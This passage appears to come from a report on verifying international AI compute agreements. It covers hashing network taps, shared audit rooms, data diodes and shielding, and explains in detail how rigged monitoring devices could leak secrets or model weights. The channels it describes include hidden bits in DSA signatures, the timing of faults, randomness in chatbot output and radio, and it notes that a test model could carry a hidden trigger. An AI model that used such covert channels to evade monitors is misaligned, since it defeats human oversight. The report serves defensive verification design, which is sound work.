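An AI audit needs far more computing than a warhead check. The verifier may want to confirm that a certain model produced a certain answer, which means running the model again. Naci Cankaya, lead author of the hashing proposal described earlier, sets out a way to do this in the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). As in that proposal, the verifier receives only hashes from a network tap, and the host keeps the records. The tap hashes data packets in batches, without identifying whether a batch contains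 a chatbot's answer or part of a file. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else, and it keeps a list of which hashes belong to which requests or files. An audit then has three steps:

1. The verifier chooses hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the matching records.
2. The host loads those records into isolated computers in its own building. There are at least three: one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed tests, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
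3. If the computers agree, both sides receive the result. If they disagree, no result leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

This design avoids the problem that stalled the nuclear barriers, because neither side has to trust the other's chips. If the verifier's computer is rigged, it can't release a secret through the official output unless the host's computer produces the same output. The same requirement prevents a rigged host computer from passing a violation on its own.

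The trusted computers can be simple because they can hand the heavy calculations to fast, untrusted AI chips. They give a chip the inputs but not the answer the host recorded, so a rigged chip can't just copy it.

The main danger to the host is that the verifier's computer handles the host's secrets, possibly including model weights, inside the host's own building. A hidden radio signal could carry secrets out without going through the comparison of outputs, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. The audit room may need only about three racks, so the host can guard it much more closely than a whole data center. Cankaya and colleagues earlier proposed sending the records to a separate facility. Sharing one facility among several data centers would leave fewer rooms to guard, but the host would have to move its secrets there safely.

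Repeating the computation exactly is also difficult. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can change the result slightly. The host therefore has to log details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processed together. If the audit instead allows small differences, a dishonest host can hide some information in its outputs.

### Guessing what a hash contains

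A good hash function is impractical to reverse, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches. Chatbots often send one token at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities for each token and read the whole answer.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much data a hash has to cover to prevent someone from recovering the data by guessing. A specialized chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could try about 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month, enough to cover every sequence of three tokens but not every sequence of four. Real text is easier to guess, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the limit rises to nearly seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing batches of about 100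 packets.

Larger batches don't help if the verifier already has the contents. It could split a public file in the same way, hash the batches, and compare the results with the host's hashes to learn whether the host had downloaded the file. Unpredictable details such as timestamps may prevent this, but a host can't count on every batch containing them. It would be safer for the host to add 256 secret random bits to each batch before hashing it, because the verifier would then have to guess those bits as well as the contents.

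A rigged tap could also leak secrets through its choice of padding. It could try different values until the first ten bits of the hash matched ten bits of a secret, which would take about 1,000 attempts. The hash would still be correct when the host checked it. Some digital signatures can hide messages in a similar way. If the host chose the padding instead, it still couldn't substitute a different record later, but it could hide messages for an accomplice who saw the hashes.

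The two sides should therefore choose the padding together. For other random values, Cankaya and colleagues propose that each side commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Without a change, that method would show the verifier the padding here, and the verifier could start guessing again. Instead, the host could commit to a secret number by sending its hash, and the verifier could reply with a random number. A fixed formula would then combine the two into padding for each batch. The host couldn't steer the result, and the verifier couldn't calculate it without the host's number. The tap would have to know the padding but couldn't choose it.

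### What yes-or-no answers can leak

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers a day carry at most 1,000 bits. At that rate, the 560 billion bits in the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1.5 million years to leak.

Small secrets are much easier to extract. A 128-bit encryption key would take 128 questions, and a secret 100-character instruction, at eight bits per character, would take less than a day.

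Comparing the computers' outputs wouldn't prevent a test program from leaking secrets through its answers. If an approved program checks whether the fifth bit of a key is a one, every computer working correctly will give the same answer. The host therefore has to examine the test programs, and in Cankaya's design the trusted computers could be set to run only programs that both sides had signed. The verifier should also have to pick records at random, since otherwise it could return to the most interesting ones.

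Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to apply new tests to old records, because a cheating host can't predict what those tests will look for. But the host must then review every new test. Tests that use an AI model to judge whether an activity is forbidden are particularly hard to review. A verifier could train the model to respond to something unrelated to the treaty, and the host might not discover this by examining the model's weights.

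Cankaya says that a rigged computer can also leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, and suggests an agreed limit on faults. The leak can be larger if the verifier sees which answer failed. If the computer gives 1,000 answers a day and the host tolerates up to three faults among them, about 167 million patterns of faults are possible. Each day's pattern can carry 27 bits, enough to leak a 128-bit key in five days.

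The host could greatly reduce this leak by releasing only one combined answer a day, either that every sampled record passed or that something went wrong. A disagreement between the computers would have to count as "something went wrong", since a separate error message would carry extra information. A key would then take at least 128 days to leak, and leaking it would typically produce a failure on about half of those days, which the host would notice.

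If every record passes, the verifier loses little by receiving only a verdict, because a clean random sample is equally good evidence whether the verifier receives thousands of answers or one. After a failure, the verifier needs to know more, but it can find one bad record among 1,000 with only ten further yes-or-no answers. The agreement could set a separate limit for such investigations.

### On-site computers or mathematical proofs

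Parts of Cankaya's design already exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to copy and timestamp traffic, and commercial programmable chips can compute hashes fast enough for busy links. Cankaya has also reproduced the exact rounding of a language model with four billion weights, which is much smaller than the leading models. But the full audit room is still a design, and Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install the computers, power them and load data into them securely.

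A zero-knowledge proof could eliminate the need for the verifier's computer in the room. The host would prove that it knows secret data w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is a public calculation, x is a public input and y is the result. The secret data could include the model weights and a user's prompt. The proof would also have to show that the records match the hashes from the tap. Otherwise, the host could prove something true about different data.

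These proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. A data center with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and run nearly 11,000 random checks a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, but this assumes that the computing needed keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

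Cost may be less of an obstacle than accuracy. Current proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips. They also usually require the host to reveal the model's architecture, although researchers have found a way to hide it for some image-processing networks. Proving how a host trained a model is harder, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such proofs among the least mature tools for verifying a treaty.

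On-site computers are the better choice for a broad audit in the near term because they can repeat calculations more exactly and run more complicated tests than proofs can. Proofs would suit a host that refuses to let a rival's computer access its weights, if the verifier accepts narrower checks, such as whether an approved model produced a particular answer. The host would still have to limit the questions, because a truthful yes or no reveals just as much with a proof as without one.

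## Can a secret message hide inside a genuine reading?

A device that is allowed to send only yes or no usually has to sign each answer, and a rigged device can hide a message in the signature. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel. The host can confirm that the answer is true and the signature is valid without noticing the hidden message.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, discovered the problem in 1978 in a plan for counting American missiles.

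### A thousand silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ross Anderson describes the plan in "Nuclear Command and Control", a chapter of his security textbook. Trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and send the answer to Moscow through an American monitoring station. More than 100 "missile" answers would reveal a violation.

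Opening a few silos at random would have been simpler, but the American military thought this too inaccurate, according to Klaus Schmeh on ScienceBlogs. The arithmetic supports this. With 100 missiles in the field, a sample of 20 silos would contain five or more missiles only about 4% of the time. But if the Americans had secretly doubled the number to 200, it would still contain fewer than five about 63% of the time.

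Because the Americans relayed the sensors' reports, Moscow needed to know that nobody had changed "missile" to "no missile". Encrypting the reports would have prevented the Americans from seeing what else the sensors were sending. With a digital signature instead, both sides could read the report. The sensor would sign it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature but not forge one.

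Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo, since they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A sensor could truthfully report "missile" while hiding the silo's number in the report's signature. The Americans planned to keep secret which unit was in which silo, so either the sensor would also have had to work out its position or Moscow would have had to learn where each unit went. Simmons says the earliest subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits, but at two bits per report, five reports would have been enough to send all ten.

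The defense contractor TRW and the NSA had developed the system. Sandia was helping to design the hardware but did not see the system until the experts had approved it. The NSA accepted that Simmons's attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

Simmons may have named the wrong missile. Schmeh connects the plan to SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty. One of his readers objected that SALT II required no such cut in Minuteman missiles and suspected that Simmons meant the newer MX. Gizmodo's *How to Hide a Nuclear Missile* describes a very similar MX plan, which an advisory panel on basing the missile studied in 1981. Simmons was closer to the events than his critics, but he was writing about 20 years later. The weakness would have been the same with either missile. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons says cost was the reason.

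### Ten bits in a signature

Schmeh could not tell from Simmons's account how the original attack worked. Anderson's textbook explains the idea using the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US standard from the 1990s. The US standards agency now allows DSA only for checking existing signatures (NIST, 2023), but DSA's widely used successor, ECDSA, has the same weakness.

DSA uses three public numbers: a large prime p, a smaller prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers repeat every q steps when only the remainders after division by p are kept. The signer has a secret key x and publishes y = g^x mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. For each signature, the signer picks a new random number k and calculates

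r = (g^k mod p) mod q

s = (H + xr)/k mod q

where H is a hash of the message. The signature is the pair (r, s). To check it, anyone can calculate (g^(H/s) × y^(r/s) mod p) mod q and compare the result with r. The two exponents combine to give k again, so the check succeeds whichever k the signer picked.

A small example shows the signer's freedom to choose k. Let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and x = 3, so that y = 8, and let H = 5 stand for "missile present". The signature is (5, 5) if k = 4 and (4, 3) if k = 2, and both are valid. For the first, H/s and r/s are both 1, so the checker calculates 2 × 8 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11 and so matches r. If the sensor's builders have agreed that an odd r means the northern half of the field and an even r the southern half, the choice of k sends them one extra bit.

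To send ten bits, they could agree to use bits 72 to 81 of r. The sensor tries one k after another until those bits match the silo's number. Each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the search takes 1,024 tries on average, and the chance of needing more than 5,000 is below 1%. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that the work doubles with every extra bit. Sending 20 bits would therefore take about a million tries. Since r doesn't depend on the message, the sensor can search while idle and answer without a suspicious delay.

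The host can't detect the hidden message by reading the report, because the visible words are the ones an honest sensor would send. The hidden bits are in r, which is supposed to look random, and an honest sensor could have produced the same r by chance. The host might notice if the same ten bits appeared in every signature, but the sensor could scramble them differently each time with a key shared with Moscow. Taking a sample sensor apart might expose the search program, but only if that unit contained it.

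An accomplice who knows the signing key x can receive much more. The formula for s then gives k directly:

k = (H + xr)/s mod q

A verifier who knows the signing key can recover k, the random number used in each signature, so the device can put a message straight into k without searching. Simmons estimated that the most popular signature methods could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature this way. The verifier may already have the key from loading it into the device. If not, a rigged device could first leak a 160-bit key over 16 signatures, at ten bits each, and then start putting messages directly into k.

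The danger to an AI data center depends on how often its monitoring devices sign. A network tap that signed once a second and hid 200 bits in each signature would take about 89 years to leak the 560 billion bits of the earlier example model. It could leak a set of secret extra weights a thousandth of that size in about 32 days. If the tap instead signed a summary of its hashes once a minute, leaking those extra weights would take more than five years, although a single signature could still hide a 128-bit encryption key.

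### Signatures that leave no choice

The simplest remedy is a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. Anderson recommends RSA. In its basic form, the signer turns a message m into the signature S = m^d mod n, where d is secret. The host can check the signature without knowing d, using the public numbers e and n to confirm that S^e mod n = m. Only one S passes this test, so a rigged device cannot hide a message in its choice of signature.

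Designers of sealed seismic stations for monitoring a nuclear test ban also chose RSA, but Anderson gives other reasons for that choice. The stations produced about 100 million bits of data a day, and the two sides had no third party they both trusted.

Some versions of RSA mix random padding into the message before signing, which lets the device choose among valid signatures again, so the agreement would have to specify a version with fixed padding. A device that generates its own key could also hide something in the public number n, as Desmedt noted in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (1988), but only once per key. A large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures, which matters for equipment that may stay in place for decades.

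A promise to calculate k by a fixed rule gives the host much less protection than the previous remedy. NIST (2019) proposed adopting two signature methods of this kind, in which an honest device always produces the same signature for the same message. But a rigged device can ignore the rule, and its signature will still pass the check. In the small example, the rule might require k = 4, but the host would also accept the signature made with k = 2.

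To check whether the device followed the rule, the host would need the secret from which the device calculates k, but with that secret the host could also forge the verifier's readings. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in security keys, the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites. A browser could check a key's behavior if it stored a copy of the key's secret, but anyone who broke into the browser could then steal the secret. The device could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it had followed the rule, but that would take a lot of computing.

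The verifier could also disclose the secret when it retired a device, so the host could recheck every old signature. This might deter a verifier that feared exposure, but it would not recover anything already leaked.

### Random numbers made by both sides

Sometimes a device can't avoid random numbers. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose has to fill in values such as the starting sequence numbers of network connections. Predictable values would let outsiders hijack the connections, but whoever chose the values alone could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore produce them with a coin-flip protocol:

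1. The host's number generator picks a random number and sends a hash of it. The verifier's generator does the same.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its number.
3. Each side checks the other's number against the hash.
4. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

If the host's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1100, the result is 1010. In practice, the numbers have to be much longer, or one side could guess the other's from its hash. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random. The gateway would use the results in a fixed order, and both sides could watch its output to confirm this.

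The same protocol won't work for k, because both sides learn the result, and anyone who knows k can calculate the secret key from a single signature. The host has to influence k without learning it.

Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes an early solution. The device picks k₁ and sends the host u = g^k₁ mod p. The host replies with a random k₂, and the device signs with the product of k₁ and k₂. The host then checks that (u^k₂ mod p) mod q equals r. This stops the device from controlling r but lets the host control it, because the host sees u before picking k₂ and can search for a k₂ that puts its own message into the signature. Simmons called this the Cuckoo's Channel. Under an AI agreement, a host could use it to smuggle information out of a monitored building in the verifier's reports.

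Poelstra and Nick, in *Anti-Exfil*, describe a protocol that closes both channels. They built it for hardware wallets, which are devices that store the keys to people's Bitcoin. Applied to a monitoring device and written in DSA's terms, it works like this:

1. The host picks a random number b and sends the device a hash of it.
2. The device picks k₀ and sends back R = g^k₀ mod p.
3. The host reveals b, and the device checks it against the hash.
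4. Both sides calculate h, a hash of R and b together. The device signs with k = k₀ + h mod q.
5. The host confirms that r = (R × g^h mod p) mod q.

The device has to send R before it receives b, or it could search for a k₀ that produces chosen bits. The host has to commit to b before it receives R for a similar reason. Without that commitment, the host could also get the device to sign three times with the same R and different values of b, then calculate the secret key from the three signatures.

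The extra steps in joint signing take little time. On a security key that Google employees used, Dauterman and colleagues' version raised login time from 23 to 57 milliseconds. That delay would not be a problem for a monitoring device that signs once a minute.

Desmedt proposed in 1988 that the host country take part in producing the verifier's signatures instead of only reading them. He also pointed out that if the verifier sends a device random-looking questions to test that it is genuine, those questions could contain secret instructions. The host can prevent this by mixing its own random numbers into the questions.

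RSA with fixed padding is probably the better choice for signing reports, because the host can check each signature on its own before forwarding it. Jointly generated random numbers suit values that must be unpredictable. Neither remedy affects messages hidden in the timing or brightness of a device's light pulses, so the host has to remove those separately.

### Silence as a signal

A rigged device can also send information by pretending to fail. In Poelstra and Nick's protocol, the device can work out r as soon as the host reveals b. If r doesn't contain the bits the device is meant to send, it can fake a breakdown, and the host may then start again with a new b. Forcing ten chosen bits into one signature this way would take about 1,023 failures on average, which the host would almost certainly notice.

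A more patient attacker could use failures to make k slightly less random over many signatures and then calculate the signing key. Poelstra and Nick say this would take at least about 40 visible failures. libwally's *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, the documentation for a wallet software library, puts the number above 100, based on what cryptographers knew in 2020. Both recommend restarting with the same b, so that a retry produces the same signature. The documentation also warns that failures keep adding up if the owner replaces the device but keeps the signing key.

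No signature method can force a device to respond, so signing devices also need the agreed limit on faults that Cankaya proposes for the audit room. In both cases, each deliberate fault or failure to respond leaks one bit, or more if the verifier can see which report is missing.

A device that reports every minute sends 1,440 reports a day, so the choice of which one to skip can carry more than ten bits, enough to identify a silo. If the device were allowed ten faults in a 30-day month, their timing could carry about 132 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Ten is not an especially generous allowance, since a device with no hidden function that failed once in 10,000 reports would have about four faults a month.

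Sending fewer reports would help a lot. With one report a day, a single fault in a month could carry only about five bits, and the same honest device would fail about once in 27 years. But the verifier might learn of a violation a day late. The host could also hold every report until a scheduled time and let the device retry before then, so the verifier would see only lasting failures.

The host can also fake hardware failures to send a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day, based on the breakdowns Meta recorded while training its Llama 3 model. If each failure cut off a chatbot's answer somewhere in its first 8,000 tokens, the stopping point could carry up to 13 bits, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day. They suggest screening the records for unusual failure rates, or having the gateway add fake failures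 that outsiders can't tell from real ones.

The host could hide far more in a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot chooses many of its words partly at random. Even if the verifier repeated the calculations and allowed only small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of a bit per token could get through. At 2,000 tokens a second from each of the 200,000 chips, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the calculations exactly would remove this channel because only one answer would pass the check, which is also why RSA protects a sensor's report.

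## What do one-way links and host review of outgoing data protect?

A one-way link can keep commands out of a facility or secrets in, depending on its direction. Most proposals for monitoring AI data centers need data to travel both ways, because the verifier has to ask questions and receive answers. The host therefore also has to check outgoing data, preferably before it leaves.

### How a data diode works

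A data diode is hardware that lets data cross a link in one direction only. An ordinary fiber connection has a laser and a light detector at each end, so both ends can send and receive. A diode has no working path for light back to the sender, so the receiving computer can't reply no matter what software it runs.

In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe building a one-way link called a data diode for about $70. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. They used a fiber splitter to connect two converters that turn electrical network signals into light. One branch of the splitter carried the sender's light to the receiver. The other looped back to the sender, which would otherwise have failed to set up the connection. They covered the receiver's transmitter with electrical tape.

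A firewall also restricts traffic, but it uses software rules, which an attacker can change by exploiting a flaw in the firewall. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) contrasts this digital logic with the physical law that a one-way link relies on.

Ordinary network software often fails over one-way links because it relies on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind much internet traffic, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends anything missing. A unidirectional gateway handles this by placing a computer on each side of the one-way link. The computer on the sending side issues the confirmations itself, and the one on the receiving side opens a new connection to the destination but passes nothing back across the link.

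The computers on either side of an optical diode can have flaws. A certification document from OPSWAT (2024), which sells such a diode, describes Linux machines on both sides, along with a web interface and a configuration database. An attacker might break into one of these machines but still couldn't send data backward through the fiber.

The receiver also can't request lost data over a one-way link. When Story and den Besten tested netcat, a basic transfer program, only about 94% of transfers succeeded. Almost all the losses occurred because the receiving program fell behind, and lost packets often came in clusters. A monitoring device could send every report twice, but it should probably pause before sending the second copy, or both might be lost in the same cluster. Reliability matters more here than in most networks because a verifier may suspect the host of removing a missing report.

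### Which way should the diode point?

Nuclear plants use data diodes mainly to stop attackers from reaching their controls, so the diodes let data flow only outward. Intelligence agencies use diodes that let data flow only inward, which allows them to bring ordinary data into a classified network without letting secrets out.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), recommends that the networks of a plant's most critical systems end at the same boundary as the physical area that protects them. It suggests data diodes as one way to do this.

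The host of an AI monitoring system has to worry both about commands coming in and about data leaking out. An outward diode, which only lets data leave, prevents anyone at the verifier's headquarters, or a hacker who has broken into it, from sending commands to a tap in the data center. Without one, a single break-in at the headquarters might give the hacker a route to devices in every monitored country. But the diode doesn't stop a rigged tap from sending out whatever it has recorded.

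A one-way outbound link on the reporting line also doesn't block every instruction to the monitoring equipment. A network tap reads traffic that arrives from outside the building, so someone posing as a customer could hide a trigger for a rigged tap in an ordinary request.

An inward diode lets the verifier send challenges to the audit room, a set of isolated computers that would check the host's records. In Cankaya's design, the sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. Leaving those parts out is safer than taping over a working laser. The host also attaches splitters on both sides of the diode to watch for light traveling backward. But the link can still deliver a malicious program, or a challenge that exploits a flaw in the computer reading it.

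The audit room needs a second link to send out its verdicts. New Zealand's government security manual, published by the intelligence agency GCSB, explains that separate one-way paths make it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to attack a system and to extract information from it. However, a rigged computer connected to both links could receive an instruction over one and send the answer over the other, so two one-way links in opposite directions don't protect the host's secrets unless the host also controls what goes out.

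### Copying a nuclear plant's instruments

The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), developed at Sandia, copies an operator's data for inspectors without letting signals back into the operator's equipment. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes it as a box slightly under ten centimeters long that sits on the cable between a sensor and the operator's instruments.

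The operator's wires run through the box unbroken, so their signal continues even if the box loses power. A small circuit senses the signals and passes a copy across an electrical barrier, where one-way buffers stop anything from returning.

EDAS protects the operator's instruments much better than the operator's secrets. The inspectors receive a copy of every bit that travels along the cable in either direction. The EDAS box encrypts that copy with a key it shares with the inspectors' computer, so the operator can't read the outgoing data to confirm that the box is sending nothing else.

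The prototype runs Linux and uses an ordinary two-way TCP connection on the inspectors' side of the barrier. Someone who took over the inspectors' computer might therefore be able to attack the prototype, but the barrier should still keep them out of the operator's instruments.

The developers later tested EDAS in a field trial. According to Thomas, Baldwin and Hymel in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, one aim was to confirm whether the approach was compatible with operators' concerns. An operator may accept such a device if the inspectors are entitled to all the data on the cable. But the host of an AI data center would need to be able to read and check whatever the device sends.

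### How the host reviews a tap's output

The design by Cankaya and colleagues makes this possible because the tap sends only hashes. The review works like this:

1. The tap hashes each batch of traffic and sends the result along a fiber toward the verifier. In Cankaya's later version it sends no timestamps, since their last digits could hide a message. Each side records the time when the hash arrives.
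2. A splitter sends part of the light to the host. The host recalculates the hash from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two.
3. The rest of the light enters a device that the host controls. This converts the signal to electrical form, then sends the same bits again with its own laser at fixed times.
4. A second splitter, placed after the host's device, returns a copy to the verifier's hash processor in the tap. The processor compares it with what it originally sent, so it can tell if the host has changed anything. The other part of the light continues to the verifier.

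Comparing the bits wouldn't reveal all hidden data, because a rigged tap could send the correct hash while slightly varying the color, brightness or timing of the light. The host therefore needs to convert the signal to plain bits and resend them with its own laser, which removes these variations.

Both sides can check a splitter fairly easily. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibers, with no electronics, and either side could examine one under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. However, a splitter weakens the light, and because it doesn't enforce a direction, the line still needs a diode. Cankaya and colleagues say the whole arrangement has not yet been tested in hardware.

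The comparison would expose a tap that sent part of an encryption key in place of a hash, but not a message hidden in a valid signature. Preventing that requires the remedies described earlier, such as signature schemes that allow only one valid signature for each message.

Even a tap working as intended could reveal how busy the data center is, because more traffic produces more hashes. The host could prevent this by requiring the same number of hashes every second, with hashes of empty batches filling the gaps. If each batch included the secret padding proposed earlier, the verifier couldn't tell which hashes came from empty batches, but the host could still check them.

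### Checking before or after release

If the host receives only a copy of the outgoing data, it may not discover a leak until the data have reached the verifier. A full 100-gigabit link carrying 200-byte packets would produce 625,000 hashes a second if each hash covered 100 packets. At 256 bits per hash, up to 160 million bits could escape each second before the host noticed.

A rigged tap that replaced all the hashes with stolen data could send the 560 billion bits of the earlier example model in 58 minutes, if the weights had passed through it. A set of extra weights a thousandth of that size would take 3.5 seconds. A host that compared the hashes once a day would find strong evidence of the theft but could not undo it.

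The prospect of being caught would deter only a verifier that still wanted to keep the treaty.

The host's device could prevent the leak by holding each hash until its comparison is finished and releasing it only if it matches. Holding the hashes for one second would take just 20 megabytes of memory.

Larger batches would also reduce how much a rigged tap could send. With one hash per 10,000 packets, the example model would take about four days to leak instead of an hour. But the host would have to load 100 times as much data into the audit room to answer a challenge about a single hash.

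Holding data before release works best when the host can predict exactly what the device should send. Camera images are harder to review because the host can't predict them exactly. The host can look at a picture before releasing it, but can't easily rule out a message hidden in slight changes to pixel brightness. Hashing the picture and keeping the original on site would avoid that problem, but the verifier would then need another way to examine the picture.

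### Delay and the power to censor

A fixed one-second delay would hardly matter to a verifier that may not challenge a record until weeks later. The delay should stay the same even when the comparison runs into difficulty, because a rigged tap might otherwise send information by making some checks take longer.

Long delays would be more dangerous for the verifier. If the host could hold hashes for a day, it might realize that the tap had recorded forbidden work and stage a breakdown before the hashes got out. The agreement should therefore allow only the time the comparison needs.

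The host controls the building, so it could cut the cable even without a review. But the review lets it justify blocking a report by saying the hash was wrong. To limit this power, the agreement could let the host block a hash but not edit it, and require the host to preserve both the rejected hash and the traffic. An investigator could then recalculate the hash from that traffic in the audit room and see whether the tap or the host was at fault.

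The verifier also has to know when data is missing. Cankaya suggests having the tap periodically sign a summary of all its hashes, so the verifier can detect any that the host has dropped. If the host blocks the summaries too, the verifier will at least notice that they have not arrived.

Sending an explicit alarm is more difficult. The verifier's hash processor can detect that the host has altered a hash, but it can reach the verifier only through the host's device. Cankaya lists a sufficiently secure alarm channel as an open question. A separate line bypassing that device would help the verifier, but it would also let a rigged tap send out data the host hasn't reviewed. The host would probably be safer if a prolonged silence served as the alarm and the agreed limit on faults stopped a device from sending messages through repeated short silences.

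### Radio and other paths around the cable

A review of the cable is useless if a rigged device can send secrets by radio. MIRI surveyed such paths for the opposite problem, a host that tries to smuggle data past the verifier's taps, but the same physics applies when the host suspects the verifier's equipment. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

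C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. Shielding reduces S, while a jammer increases N.

Suppose a device transmits over a band one gigahertz wide, and its signal reaches a receiver outside the building 1,000 times stronger than the noise. The device could send at most about 10 billion bits a second, enough to send the example model in less than a minute. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. With such an enclosure, the signal would be 10 million times weaker than the noise, and the limit would fall to about 144 bits a second.

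At that rate, the model would take more than 120 years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would leak in less than a second. Raising the noise another thousandfold would increase the time to leak the key to only about 15 minutes. Shielding and noise can therefore protect a large model very well while leaving small secrets exposed. Real transmitters fall short of the theoretical limit, but a host shouldn't rely on that to protect a key.

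The host can also listen for forbidden signals. It can subtract the jamming noise from its own receiver's readings because it generates that noise, which a spy outside can't predict. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary radios reduced the noise this way by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000. This would make it easier to detect a device transmitting strongly enough to get through the shield.

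A real enclosure is hard to keep as well sealed as a test chamber. Racks of AI chips need large openings for air, power and fiber, so MIRI recommends cheaper enclosures combined with jamming. A network tap is much smaller and should need less cooling, so the host can shield it more thoroughly than the machines it monitors. The audit room is harder to protect because its computers need more power and handle the most sensitive data.

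Power cables need filters, but even high-security filters typically let through signals in the kilohertz range. Sound can travel through metal and cooling water, so the host also has to interrupt those paths, for example with vibration-damping mounts.

MIRI estimates that parts for protecting eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, at most about half a percent of the racks' price. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, and it assumes a design that tolerates leaks of around a thousand bits a second. That rate is acceptable when a host is trying to smuggle out a model but far too high when a verifier is trying to steal a key. Protecting the audit room would therefore cost the host more per rack, though the room is small.

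### The software that remains

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes the safe movement of data between networks with different levels of trust as a way to manage risk, and warns against relying on a single device to eliminate it. The diode controls only which way data flows, and the computers at either end can still have flaws.

AI has made those flaws easier to find. Story and den Besten write that it is speeding up the discovery of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. These exploits used to be scarce, so attackers saved them for valuable targets. A major intelligence service would always have been willing to use one on a monitoring device in a rival's AI data center, so the bigger change may be that smaller states and criminals can now attack the device too.

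A one-way optical link has no path for light in the reverse direction, so AI can't send data back through it, however good it becomes at hacking. The remaining danger is in the programs that have to read data from someone the host doesn't trust.

A tap receives whatever outsiders send to the data center. Cankaya wants the tap's functions fixed in circuits that read only each packet's addressing information and basic structure. This leaves an attacker much less to exploit than a general-purpose computer running Linux would.

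The host's reviewing computer is also at risk, because it reads the output of a device that the verifier may have rigged. If a malformed message let the tap take over that computer, the computer could approve every later leak. The host can make this much harder by accepting only 256-bit blocks and comparing them in a simple circuit that the tap can't reprogram. The device that forwards the hashes should be equally simple.

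The audit room has the most software and therefore the greatest risk. Its computers must read challenges, reassemble files and run new test programs, some of which may use AI models. The computers check one another's results, but AI could weaken this protection by making it easier to find a separate flaw in each system.

Maintenance can undo much of the benefit of a one-way link. The NRC lists portable media and mobile devices among its attack pathways. A technician's laptop plugged into a tap creates a temporary two-way connection that bypasses the diode and the host's review. If the tap had stored 560 billion bits, the laptop could copy them in less than ten minutes at one gigabit a second.

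Neither side would trust a laptop supplied by the other, or repairs made by the other. It would be better to design the tap without a maintenance port or permanent storage, so that a faulty unit has to be replaced. The old unit could stay in the host's building until both sides had agreed how to examine or destroy it.

Updates are a harder problem for programmable equipment. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* also reports an NCSC warning that AI is accelerating cyber risks as organizations prepare for large-scale software updates. A company can install a fix the same day, but under a treaty both sides would want to examine it first, so a known flaw would remain unpatched during the review.

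The host, too, can use AI to search the equipment's code for flaws before accepting it and to compare each update with the previous version. This helps most with small programs whose complete code both sides can see, and less with hidden features in a chip or with a test program that contains a large AI model.

A fixed-function tap behind an outward diode could probably run for years without an update. The audit room would need new test programs as the rules and the host's models changed. Between audits, the host could disconnect the room and switch off its computers, which would leave an attacker far less time to exploit any flaw in them.

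## How can a host check equipment that another state supplied?

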